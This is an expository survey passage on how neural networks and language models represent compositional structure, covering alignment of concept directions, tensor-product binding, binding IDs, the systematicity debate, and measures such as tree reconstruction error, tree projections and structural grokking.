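Real networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, which can create new interactions. ReLU, the most common simple one, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit's value before ReLU is 2 for a red square, 0 for a blue square, 0 for a red circle and −2 for a blue circle. Going from circle to square adds 2 in either colour. After ReLU, the blue circle's value is 0, so the same step still adds 2 for red objects but nothing for blue ones. With many units, each losing a different part of the step, the circle-to-square changes for red and blue objects come to point in different directions.

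Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide networks with the same symmetry, ReLU and a smooth S-shaped function called erf both multiply α by a factor between 0 and 1, so they can weaken a positive alignment but not strengthen it. After training with erf, the alignment before the nonlinearity stays close to the linear law, whereas with ReLU it depends much more on the inputs. When the targets have no interactions, α is always 1 in the linear model. In the ReLU model, α is guaranteed to be 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the concept, and it approaches −1 if the interaction is far stronger.

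Given the weakening effect, removing a nonlinearity just before reading the representation might give better probes from existing models. Yang and colleagues tried this on two transformers that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that their proof does not cover. They removed the GELU from a single block, ran the model again and measured the alignment right after that block. In Gemma 4, the GELU is part of a gate, so they made that gate linear.

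The first model was DINOv3, a large 24-block vision model from Meta. On 4,000 images of the cubes and spheres, at every block the change either raised the alignment for shape or had no effect. Even without the change, alignment tended to improve with depth, as the linear theory predicts.

The second was Gemma 4 E2B, a language model from Google with 35 blocks. The concepts were 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, each with 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua". The model received each word on its own, so the context here is the word's meaning, and the test is whether the step from Spanish to English is the same for "water" as for "bread". For each concept, α was the average cosine over all 3,160 pairs of such steps. Removing the nonlinearity from the last block raised α for all 18 concepts, from an average of 0.207 to 0.242. Yang and colleagues also trained probes on 40 of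 the word pairs and tested them on the other 40. Without the nonlinearity, average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and it fell for only one concept, French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

Alignment improves consistently, but accuracy rises only slightly. Each concept had 80 test words, so the gain is less than one correct word per concept, and the fall for French–Spanish is one word. Many of the concepts also share English words, so the 18 tests are not independent.

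The starting values are more informative. An average cosine of 0.207 is far below what the exact form of the linear representation hypothesis requires, yet the probes were right 94% of the time. One reason is that they learned from 40 contexts. If 40 steps of equal length all have a cosine of 0.207 with one another and with a new step, their average has a cosine of about 0.43 with the new step, because averaging cancels much of what is specific to single words. A probe trained on many contexts can therefore find a usable common direction even when a concept's representation varies considerably between contexts.

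### Alignment and performance on new tasks

These measurements concern what a researcher can read from a representation. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) compared alignment with performance on new combinations of rules. Each task combined a logical rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule. For example, a person might judge whether two stimuli were both red and answer with a particular finger. With four rules of each kind, there were 64 tasks. People practised four tasks that together covered all 12 rules. They then got 84% right on the new combinations and 88% on the practised ones, where guessing would give 25%.

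Brain scans taken during the tasks showed significant alignment for all three kinds of rule. Sensory rules were aligned mainly in higher visual areas and regions that direct visual attention, logical rules mainly in frontal and parietal areas, and motor rules in areas that control movement. The average cosines in these regions were 0.15, 0.22 and 0.29, respectively. Noise pulls these cosines towards zero, so it is hard to tell how well aligned the underlying codes are.

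Ito and colleagues then trained small networks with two hidden layers on simpler exercises before testing them on the full tasks, none of which they had seen:

| Earlier training | Accuracy on the 64 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Single rules | 32% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% |
| Single rules and pairs | 92% |

All three kinds of earlier training raised alignment. During the combined training, alignment and accuracy on the full tasks rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that aligned representations directly helped the networks to generalise. But many things improve together while a network trains. In the last two rows of the table, adding single rules to pairs raised accuracy by 21 percentage points without a significant increase in alignment, which suggests that something else also contributed. Networks could also generalise without the earlier training.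 One learned 60 of the full tasks and then got 96% right on the remaining four, although it needed up to 4.2 times as many examples in total.

Changing the alignment directly is a better test of whether it matters. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave language models a text version of the monkeys' task, with four nonsense words in place of the images. They classed a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance right after its first error following a reversal, a criterion taken from a study of human neurons, *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024). In Llama and Qwen models, sessions with inference had higher alignment and better probe transfer for the rule set, mainly in the middle and higher layers.

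Larger models inferred more often, so the difference between sessions could partly reflect differences between models. Training experiments provide stronger evidence. When Zeng and Wang trained models to predict sequences from the task, alignment rose by about 33% and probe transfer by about 13%. When they instead trained the higher layers towards the aligned geometry, sessions with inference became 2.7 times as common. This makes it more likely that the geometry contributes to inference, although such training may alter more than the angles it targets.

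## Where meaning has to depend on context

Olah's example of two objects at once shows why a network may need more than parts that stay the same in every context. If it adds up the vectors for everything in a scene, a red square beside a blue circle and a blue square beside a red circle both give

red + square + blue + circle

The sum leaves out which colour belongs to which shape. Cognitive scientists call the task of representing these pairings the binding problem. To solve it, a network needs part of its representation to depend on how colour and shape are combined.

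### Fillers and roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a general solution that describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", for example, "first letter" is a role and "a" fills it. For the coloured shapes, the shapes can be the roles and the colours the fillers. Multiplying every number in a colour's vector by every number in a shape's vector binds the colour to the shape. The resulting grid of products is called the tensor product of the two vectors, and the sum of several objects' grids represents a scene containing them all.

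For example, let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 1) and circle (1, −1). The two scenes now have different representations:

| Scene | First row of the grid | Second row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Blue square and red circle | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

We can find the square's colour by taking the dot product of each row with the square's vector and dividing by 2, the vector's squared length. In the first scene, the top row gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the colour is (1, 0), which is red. In the second scene, the same steps give (0, 1), which is blue.

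Smolensky proves that a procedure of this kind recovers every filler exactly if each role has only one filler and no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The simple version above also requires the role vectors to be at right angles. If the vectors for square and circle had equal lengths and a cosine of 0.6, the simple version would return red plus 0.6 times blue. Choosing better multipliers removes this error.

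The method works only with suitable roles. Suppose the roles were "first word" and "second word", and a network added up the bindings for "red square" and "blue circle". The total would be the same as for "red circle" and "blue square", because both pairs have red and blue as first words and square and circle as second words. Smolensky describes this failure for pairs of letters and avoids it by using a letter's neighbour as its role. Tensor products are also large, since binding two vectors of 100 numbers each requires 10,000 units.

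They also make the alignment score harder to interpret. In the example, the step from blue to red for squares is at right angles to the same step for circles, so the alignment is 0. Yet both bindings use the same vector for red, and one rule recovers it from either. A low alignment score does not prove that a network lacks reusable parts, because the network may combine them by multiplication instead of addition.

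### How language models keep facts apart

Language models face the binding problem whenever a text mentions several things of the same kind. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They found that models add a tag to each vector, which they call a binding ID. Alice and France get tags for the first pair, and Bob and Thailand get tags for the second:

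vector for France = France + tag for the first pair

To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 examples and used it to swap the two countries' tags. Before the swap, LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. Afterwards, at most 3% of its answers matched the original text, because it now connected Alice with Thailand. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length in place of the estimated difference changed almost nothing.

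The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs in the text, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the task about capitals, where guessing would give 33%. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, although models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

Adding tags would not help if the network summed everything into a single vector. The sum for the coloured shapes would contain each tag twice, regardless of which colour went with which shape. Tags work in a transformer because it keeps a separate vector for each token, so a later token can attend to the token with the matching tag.

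A text may also state several facts about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts such as one where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors for such answers formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person's index and another for the relation's index. Shifting a vector along these directions changed the models' predictions as expected, while shifts along random directions had little effect. Moving from the first relation to the second is therefore much the same step for Sean as for Jose, so the tag is itself approximately factorised.

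Numbering becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists of up to 20 groups, such as people and the foods they love, and swapped activations between texts designed so that different lookup methods would give different answers. Position in the list determined the answer near the beginning and the end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the models relied more on two other methods. One finds the word given in the question, such as "Ann", and retrieves what is paired with it. The other uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model has worked out earlier. A combination of all three methods predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also separates binding by order from binding by word,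 and finds that order usually takes up two or three dimensions, and word identity nine or ten, in the vectors that attention compares to select tokens.

### Does "coffee" mean the same thing everywhere?

A solution to binding can leave the parts unchanged, but a more radical view is that the parts have no fixed representation. This was one of the issues in a dispute that began when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks could not explain human thought.

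Their argument from systematicity needs the premise that a word makes "approximately the same semantic contribution" to every expression containing it. Understanding "John loves the girl" helps with understanding "the girl loves John" only if "loves" means the same in both. Simple inferences need the premise too. The inference from "this is a brown cow" to "this cow is brown" would fail if "brown" meant the color in the first sentence and "dead" in the second.

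Smolensky rejected the premise for networks. In a passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, he suggests finding a representation of "coffee" by subtracting the representation of "can without coffee" from that of "can with coffee", or by doing the same with a tree or a man. He expected the results to differ considerably, which makes sense because a can contains ground coffee while a tree bears coffee as fruit. On this view, the various representations of "coffee" have only a family resemblance. In the notation for the coloured shapes, he was predicting a large interaction term.

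Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with another inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This works because "slower than" is the same relation in both premises. If the two relations were only similar, someone would have to specify the kind of similarity that makes the conclusion follow. Both being transitive is not enough. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it doesn't follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

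The objection shows that something has to stay constant, but not necessarily the whole vector. If every vector for "slower than" combined a shared component with a context-specific one, later layers could read the shared component and ignore the rest. The probes for language pairs in Gemma 4 succeeded in a similar way despite low alignment. Fodor and Pylyshyn's version of the principle also allows some variation, since it requires only approximately the same contribution in each context.

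Smolensky developed tensor products partly in response to their criticism. They give a network separate, reusable fillers and roles, so "John" can fill the role of lover in one sentence and of loved one in another. Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in 1991), answered that this still did not explain systematicity. According to Hadley, a cognitive scientist at Simon Fraser University, their argument rests on a principle of nomological necessity, or necessity by natural law. If it is a law that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, then a theory of the mind has to explain why it could not be otherwise. A network that uses tensor products can be built to have both abilities, but it can also be built to have only the first. Hadley adds that, if the argument is correct, it is doubtful whether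 any other neural network of the time would do better.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a tensor product does not literally contain its parts. A written sentence contains the word "John", but the grid of products contains no separate copy of the vector for John, so they doubted that the parts could have effects of their own. The experiments with binding IDs weaken this objection, at least for parts that a network combines by addition, because exchanging tags reversed the model's answers even though each tag is only a component of a larger vector. The objection about necessity is harder to answer with these experiments, because the tags were learned in training and appeared only in sufficiently large models.

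*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents the challenge to network theories as a dilemma. A theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, but one that explains it by building a "language of thought", an inner system of symbols with a grammar, is not an alternative to the theory that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended. The second problem affects whether the network theory is a new theory of the mind, but it does not make a network any less compositional.

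### Idioms, ambiguous words and exceptions

Philosophers have disagreed about how much the meanings of words vary with context. Russin and colleagues recount that Gilbert Ryle thought the use of words depended so much on context that it was pointless to look for a single contribution that a word makes to every sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn suspected that people often overestimate the variation because they treat several different phenomena as one.

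Idioms are exceptions to compositionality because their meaning belongs to the whole phrase. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help with "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. Adding "over" removes the idiomatic meaning, so "the man kicked over the bucket" is only about a literal bucket. A network therefore has to represent something about the combination that it cannot get from the words.

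When a word is ambiguous, the context selects one of the meanings the word already has. "Chicken" is an animal in "feed the chicken" and food in "chicken to eat". Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that if the words "feed the" could create the animal meaning, then "feed the pork" should mean feeding pigs. It does not, so "chicken" must have two meanings, each of which could be stable across contexts. But a transformer starts with the same vector for the token "chicken" in both phrases, so its later layers have to separate the two meanings.

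A word like "good" may have a single meaning, even though what counts as good depends on the thing it describes. A good book is good to read, and a good rest leaves one refreshed. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, "good" means something like "answers to the relevant interest in" the thing, which is why people know roughly what a good flurg would be without knowing what a flurg is.

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, describe a "natural tension" between compositionality, which requires some independence from context, and contextuality, which allows a word's meaning to depend on everything around it. They studied CLIP, a model from OpenAI that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. Its text encoder reads a caption as a whole, so nothing in its design guarantees that "green" contributes the same thing to every caption. They therefore approximate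 the caption vectors with sums:

vector for "a green house" ≈ average of all captions + green + house

Here the vector for "green" is called an ideal word. It is the average vector of all the captions that contain "green", such as "a green bike" and "a green car", minus the average vector of all captions. This is the best approximation without an interaction term.

Trager and colleagues gave the caption "a photo of a green house" to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses the same kind of text encoder, and the word "house" influenced the meaning of "green". When they instead gave it a sum of ideal words, computed from five colours and four objects, it produced houses that were green in colour. The approximation keeps the meaning that "green" has with most objects but loses the special meaning of the combination, so it works for a house painted green but not for a greenhouse.

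Discarding the interactions did little harm to image classification and sometimes improved it. On MIT-States, a dataset of images labelled with an adjective and a noun, comparing each image with all 28,175 possible captions gave the right pair 7.7% of the time, while using 360 ideal words gave it 11.5% of the time. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, ideal words reduced accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. On both datasets, ideal words did better than the vectors of captions containing only the adjective or only the noun. The best context-independent vector for a word may therefore be an average over its contexts rather than the vector the model gives it in isolation.

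Trager and colleagues also prove that the sums are exact if and only if, under the model, the factors are independent of each other given any image. A picture of a greenhouse breaks this condition, because "green" fits it well when paired with "house" but less well when paired with "bike". Any model that handles such exceptions correctly must include interaction terms.

### Shared and word-specific structure

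Interactions could be confined to exceptions, or they could also affect ordinary words. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested this with words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged a model's vectors for each word in each grammatical class and split each average into four terms:

walk as a verb = overall average + walk + verb + interaction

This decomposition is the same as the one for the coloured shapes, with words in place of shapes and classes in place of colours. The interaction is therefore whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb.

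Each word appears in different sentences, so chance differences between those sentences could look like an interaction. To avoid this, Houghton and colleagues split the occurrences in half, calculated the terms for each half and measured each term's size as the dot product of its two estimates. Noise that differs between the halves cancels out on average, while real structure remains.

They first trained small networks on artificial languages whose structure they controlled. Networks with ReLU sometimes developed an interaction even when the language had none. In the widest networks, it typically made up about 0.6% of the representation. Linear networks cannot do this, which fits the earlier finding that nonlinearities create interactions. So irregular words are not the only possible source of word-specific structure. Similarly, some linguists think people store frequent phrases whole even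 when the phrases are perfectly regular.

They then examined six language models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. One test compared 78 words as nouns and verbs, and the other compared 49 nouns as subjects and objects. In the last layer, the terms made up these shares of the representation, leaving aside variation between individual sentences:

| Term | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
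|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

Grammatical class accounted for the remaining 4% to 10%. The interaction was below 1% at the input and grew through the layers, where the models add information from the context. For nouns and verbs, the interaction ended up larger than the contribution of the class.

The average cosine between two words' steps from noun to verb is roughly the share of the class divided by the combined share of the class and the interaction. This puts the cosine somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, well below 1, as it was for the language pairs in Gemma 4. The models have a general direction for verbs, but much of what changes when "walk" becomes a verb is specific to that word.

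Less than 1% of the word term lay along the class direction, so the two were almost independent. The interaction overlapped with them more, with 7% to 24% of it in the space they span together. To see what else the interaction contained, Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction and trained a probe to distinguish noun uses from verb uses of the same word. In the largest model of each family, the probes were right 90% and 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For subjects and objects, the figures were 80% and 84%. The models therefore hold information about a word's class in both a shared form and a word-specific form. It would take an intervention to determine whether they use the word-specific form.

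These shares are averages over many sentences. The interaction accounted for only 2% to 8% of the total variation between tokens, while 56% to 72% was specific to the context in which the word appeared.

### A changed effect or a changed code

Context can change what a part does without changing how the network represents it. In a tensor product, the vector for red is always the same, but its contribution to the scene depends on the shape it is bound to. The same would be true of "good" if a network had one vector for it and a rule that took the noun into account. Alternatively, the representation itself can change with context, as Smolensky expected for "coffee", so that no single vector represents the part in every context.

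Swapping vectors between contexts can help to tell the two apart. If a part has a stable code, its vector should still work in another context. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for a country with those for a different country from another text, taken from the same position in the list so that the tags matched. The model then connected the new country with the person in the original text.

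A code can also change in a regular way. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that reads a word one phoneme (speech sound) at a time and then repeats it. The network has to record the order of the sounds to distinguish "gum" from "mug". The vector for a given phoneme changed direction with its position in the word, and the change was larger between positions that were further apart. The vectors also got shorter from the start of a word to the end. This partly fits an earlier proposal, in which a vector's length shows the phoneme's position and its direction shows which phoneme it is.

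Momeni and colleagues then edited the network's activations to replace one phoneme with another, such as turning "ant" into "ast". The edits worked better when they rotated the phoneme's vector by an angle proportional to its position than when they only changed its length. A control experiment confirmed that the improvement came from the rotation, not from the extra parameters it required. In recordings from 59 electrodes over the auditory cortex of nine people, responses to phonemes also became smaller later in the word. Both proposals predict this, so it does not show whether the brain's code also rotates.

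The network's phonemes are not strictly independent of context, because the vector for "m" at the start of a word differs from the one at the end. But someone who knows the vector and the rule for rotating it can work out the vector for any position. No such rule is known for the word-specific part of "walk", so a person would have to study it separately for each word.

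## Measuring whether a representation is built from its parts

The interaction term measures how far a representation departs from a plain sum of its parts, but it applies only to parts that combine in a single step. The parts of a sentence combine in several steps. In "red apples rot", "red" joins "apples", and the resulting phrase joins "rot". A network with a hierarchical code would build its vectors in the same order. Researchers have three main ways to measure how close a network comes to doing this. One requires a tree for every input, another requires only the words, and the third requires only the vectors.

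### Fitting parts to a known tree

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, assumes that the researcher already knows how each input is put together. The researcher also chooses a distance between representations and a rule for combining two vectors into one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give every basic part, such as "red" or "square", an adjustable vector.
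2. Combine these vectors with the rule, following each input's tree, to predict the vector for the whole.
3. Adjust the parts' vectors until the predictions are as close as possible to the network's actual vectors.
4. Average the distances that remain.

The average is the tree reconstruction error (TRE). It is zero if some choice of parts reproduces every representation exactly, and a lower value means a more compositional representation. For the coloured shapes, with addition as the rule and straight-line distance, TRE equals the length of the interaction term, which is 0 in layout A and about 0.35 in layout B.

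The measured error depends on the rule chosen for combining the parts. A representation built with a tensor product has a sizeable error if the rule is addition and none if the rule is the tensor product. Letting the procedure pick any rule doesn't solve this. Andreas proves that if every input has its own tree, some rule always brings the error to zero, because a rule can look up the right answer for each pair of parts. Researchers therefore have to commit to a limited family of rules in advance, and a high error may only mean that they chose the wrong family.

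Andreas compared TRE with human judgement, using vectors for words and two-word phrases that a simple model had learned from 250 million words of news. People had rated how far the meaning of each noun pair follows from its words, giving "graduate student" a high score and "gravy train" a low one. When TRE combined word vectors by addition, phrases with higher error tended to have lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.34. "Polo shirt" and "application form" were among the phrases with the lowest error, and "lip service" and "nest egg" were among those with the highest.

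In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) used an affine transformation (a weighted sum plus a constant) to predict a phrase's vector in pretrained language models from the vectors of its parts. The predictions were fairly accurate, but their accuracy mostly did not follow people's ratings of how far a phrase's meaning comes from its words. A phrase's vector can therefore be easy to predict from its parts even when its meaning is not.

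Andreas also tested whether compositional representations help with new combinations. In each of 100 pairs of networks, a "speaker" received two objects with two attributes each and sent a short string of symbols, from which a "listener" had to reconstruct the objects. Training left out a third of the possible combinations. The composition rule used to compute TRE could move symbols to different places in the message, because simple addition would lose track of which colour belongs to which shape. Languages with a lower TRE had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new combinations (a correlation of 0.50 between TRE and the gap). But they also tended to perform worse overall, largely because some speakers sent the same message for every input, which gives a low TRE and no gap but carries no information about the objects.

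Generalisation did not require a low TRE either. Two of the languages had errors of 4.30 and 2.96, yet their listeners scored almost the same on new combinations, 0.61 and 0.59.

### Searching for the tree

Supplying the tree is a problem when linguists disagree about the right one, or when a network uses a tree that nobody has proposed. Tree projections avoid this by searching for the tree whose phrase vectors depend least on context, because in a strictly bottom-up hierarchy a phrase's vector doesn't depend on the words around it. Murty and colleagues measure this dependence by how much a phrase's vector changes when the transformer can no longer see the surrounding words.

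To hide the words outside the phrase, Murty and colleagues run the sentence through the transformer with a "T-shaped" attention mask. Attention works as usual up to a chosen layer, the threshold. After that, the phrase's tokens can attend only to one another. The average of their final vectors is the phrase's context-free vector. It is fully free of context only if the threshold is zero, because otherwise the earlier layers could bring in information from outside the phrase. Murty and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best match with reference syntax trees, so their procedure depends partly on those trees, although the search itself does not use them.

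Span contextual invariance (SCI) is the distance between the two vectors for a phrase p in a sentence S:

SCI(S, p) = 1 − cos(v, ṽ)

Here v is the average vector of the phrase's tokens in the full sentence, and ṽ is the context-free vector. A low SCI means the context made little difference to the phrase's vector. The SCI of a tree is the sum of the SCIs of its phrases.

A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible binary trees, but only 210 stretches of consecutive words. The method therefore computes the SCI of each stretch once and stores it in a table, called a chart. Then, working from the top down, it tries every place to split the sentence, keeps the split whose halves have the lowest total SCI, and repeats this within each half until only single words remain. This greedy search is fast but can miss the best tree, because it never revisits a split.

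"Red apples rot" has two possible trees. With invented distances, they compare as follows:

| Tree | Two-word phrase | SCI of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| (red apples) rot | red apples | 0.1 |
| red (apples rot) | apples rot | 0.4 |

The single words and the full sentence belong to both trees, so only the two-word phrases make a difference, and the first tree wins. The tree score is the average SCI of all possible trees minus the SCI of the winner:

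tree score = (0.1 + 0.4)/2 − 0.1 = 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15

For a dataset, Murty and colleagues average this difference over sentences, estimating the first term from random splits. The subtraction prevents networks that ignore context altogether from scoring well. In such a network every phrase has an SCI of zero, so every tree fits perfectly and the tree score is zero.

The score thus measures how strongly a network favours one tree, not how well that tree fits. If the distances were 0.2 and 0.8, the score would double to 0.3, even though both phrases would depend more on their context.

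The SCI itself does limit how badly a tree can fit. Murty and colleagues prove that the total SCI of the chosen trees is an upper bound on the error of the best tree-structured approximation to the transformer:

1. Imagine a tree-structured network that outputs the context-free vector for every phrase in the chosen trees.
2. If it is large enough, such a network exists, because each phrase has only one context-free vector.
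3. Its error on each phrase is the distance between the context-free vector and the transformer's actual vector, which is the SCI.
4. The best tree-structured network does at least as well, so its total error is no larger than the total SCI.

The bound is exact if the context-free vector is also the best single substitute for the phrase's vectors across all its contexts. That was approximately true on two of the three datasets.

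The second step has the weakness that Andreas found in unrestricted rules. A large enough network could look up each phrase separately, so a low SCI shows only that some rule fits the tree, and that rule may not be simple. It also doesn't show that the transformer's attention follows the tree. Murty and colleagues call their result "functional" because it compares the vectors the two networks produce, regardless of how each network computes them.

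### What the search found

Murty and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks. In COGS, the model turns English sentences into logical formulas. In M-PCFGSET, it carries out nested operations on lists of symbols. In GeoQuery, it turns questions about American geography into database queries. Each transformer had an encoder of two, four or six layers to read the input and a small decoder to write the output. The six-layer model overfitted on GeoQuery, which has only 434 training examples, so they excluded it, leaving eight encoders.

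Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training, all but the four-layer encoder on GeoQuery. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the trees also moved closer to the reference syntax. A probe trained to predict the reference trees did not reveal this gradual change, because its accuracy levelled off early in training.

How close the trees came is less impressive. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the method finds:

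| Method | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Random trees | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| Always split off the first word | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |

A baseline that always splits off the first word uses no information about the network or the sentence. Tree projections beat it only on COGS, by 0.4 points.

The trees may still describe the network, even where they differ from textbook syntax. To check, Murty and colleagues added noise to one word and measured how much another word's final vector changed. In six of the eight encoders, the vector changed more when both words were in the same phrase of the tree than when the noisy word was equally far away but outside the phrase. With random trees, the change was similar in both cases.

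They then compared tree scores with accuracy on new combinations. For COGS and GeoQuery, they trained the four-layer model five times and saved about 100 checkpoints (copies of the network from different stages of training) from each run. Across checkpoints, both the tree score and the match with reference syntax predicted accuracy on new combinations better than in-domain accuracy (accuracy on fresh examples of the familiar kind) did. They left out M-PCFGSET, where in-domain accuracy already predicted accuracy on new combinations perfectly.

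This makes the tree score useful for picking a checkpoint when there is no test of new combinations, but, as with the alignment score, a correlation during training does not establish a cause. If in-domain accuracy reaches its ceiling early, any quantity that keeps rising, even the number of training steps, could predict later gains better than that accuracy does. The roughly 500 checkpoints for each dataset also come from only five independent runs. The GeoQuery result is harder to dismiss because that encoder did not become steadily more tree-like, but some third property could still account for both measurements.

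The training task also matters. When Murty and colleagues trained encoders only to fill in masked words, most of the tree structure did not appear. Two of five models became more tree-like by one count in the paper and three by another, and none moved towards the reference syntax. Murty and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the small datasets. Masked training can still produce abstractions, as it did in the transformer that Ferry and colleagues trained on partly masked boards.

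In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trained small transformers to predict masked words, but on 800,000 strings from an artificial language. Some strings paired the pattern BAA with a token of type M, and others paired ABA with a token of type N. Both patterns consist of two As and one B, so a network can learn the difference between M and N only by treating each pattern as a unit. In the main model, the vectors for A and B had separated by step 4,000, and those for M and N by step 39,200. In a control language where both M and N went with ABA, the vectors for M and N had still not separated after 1.5 million steps.

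So the network learned what a pattern consists of before it had fully learned where the pattern occurs, although tests of its predictions showed that the two kinds of learning overlapped. The language had only one level of nesting, and Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the network to check whether it represents the pattern first and then uses that representation, as a hierarchical code would require.

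### Measuring description length

Tree projections still need words to arrange into a tree, and many representations do not come with any. The ratio proposed by Elmoznino and colleagues, C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W), can do without them. It treats the parts as whatever strings of symbols W give the shortest description of the representations Z. That description has four components:

K(Z) = K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)

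The total has four components: a language p, which gives the probability of each string of symbols; the strings themselves, one for each representation; the rule f for turning strings into vectors; and a list of corrections for the rule's errors. C(Z) is the total divided by the sum of the last two components.

The measure counts the rule's length, so researchers don't have to restrict the choice of rule in advance. Suppose there are 10 symbols and every string has five of them. A rule that looks up each string separately needs a table with 100,000 entries, while a rule that gives each symbol a vector and joins the vectors end to end needs only 10 entries. If a speaker always sends the same message, its representations are so simple that K(Z) is low, and the ratio C(Z) is low too, whereas TRE rates such a language as highly compositional.

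The shortest description is hard to find. Elmoznino and colleagues computed C(Z) for artificial representations whose rules they knew, but they did not estimate it for a trained network. They suggest training another network to compress the vectors into strings, but warn that the result might depend on that network's design.

The estimate is manageable if the strings are given. Elmoznino and colleagues used prequential coding, in which a model predicts each representation from its string after training on the earlier pairs. The worse the prediction, the more bits it takes to record the correct representation. If a simple rule relates strings to representations, the model can predict well after few examples, which keeps the total number of bits low.

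They applied this to a communication game similar to Andreas's. Networks trained in the usual way scored 1, the lowest possible value, which means their messages were arbitrary. Scores were higher when they periodically reset the networks and trained the new ones on the previous generation's messages. A language passed on this way survives only if it is easy to learn, which favours simple rules. They also compared image captions in five natural languages and found similar scores, but this result depends on assuming that all five are equally expressive, and the captions in four of them were machine-translated from English.

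Of these measures, C(Z) requires the researcher to specify the least structure, but it also reveals the least about hierarchy because it cannot distinguish hierarchical representations from flat ones. C(Z) can be high both when a representation joins vectors end to end in a single step and when a grammar builds phrases out of other phrases.

### Hierarchical generalisation that appears late

Researchers who want to know when hierarchy develops in training have relied more on behaviour and on tree scores. In a common test, a network turns statements into questions. "The dog will chase the cat that can't climb" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can't climb?" The network could learn the linear rule of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or the hierarchical rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary. Both give the right answer here, but they give different questions for "the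 dog that can't bark will run", where the linear rule produces "Can't the dog that bark will run?" In the standard test, the network is trained on questions that fit both rules and then tested on sentences that fit only the hierarchical one.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) concluded that transformers strongly prefer the linear rule. But Murty, Sharma and colleagues, in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), found that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers with two to ten layers for 300,000 steps, long after in-domain accuracy had stopped improving. At the best depth, average accuracy on the test sentences rose from below 40% to nearly 90% for questions, and from below 50% to nearly 80% on a similar task, changing verbs from past to present tense. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after "grokking",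 in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

Unexpectedly, most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, while the shallowest and deepest models rarely or never succeeded. The tree score was also highest at the best depth. Two other candidate measures, weight size and the narrowness of attention, increased during training at every depth and did not distinguish the successful models. This comparison across depths is better evidence than a correlation across checkpoints because it involves different networks, but it covered only five depths.

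All the models, including those that failed the test, arrived at trees close to the reference syntax. The models whose vectors favoured their trees most strongly generalised best.

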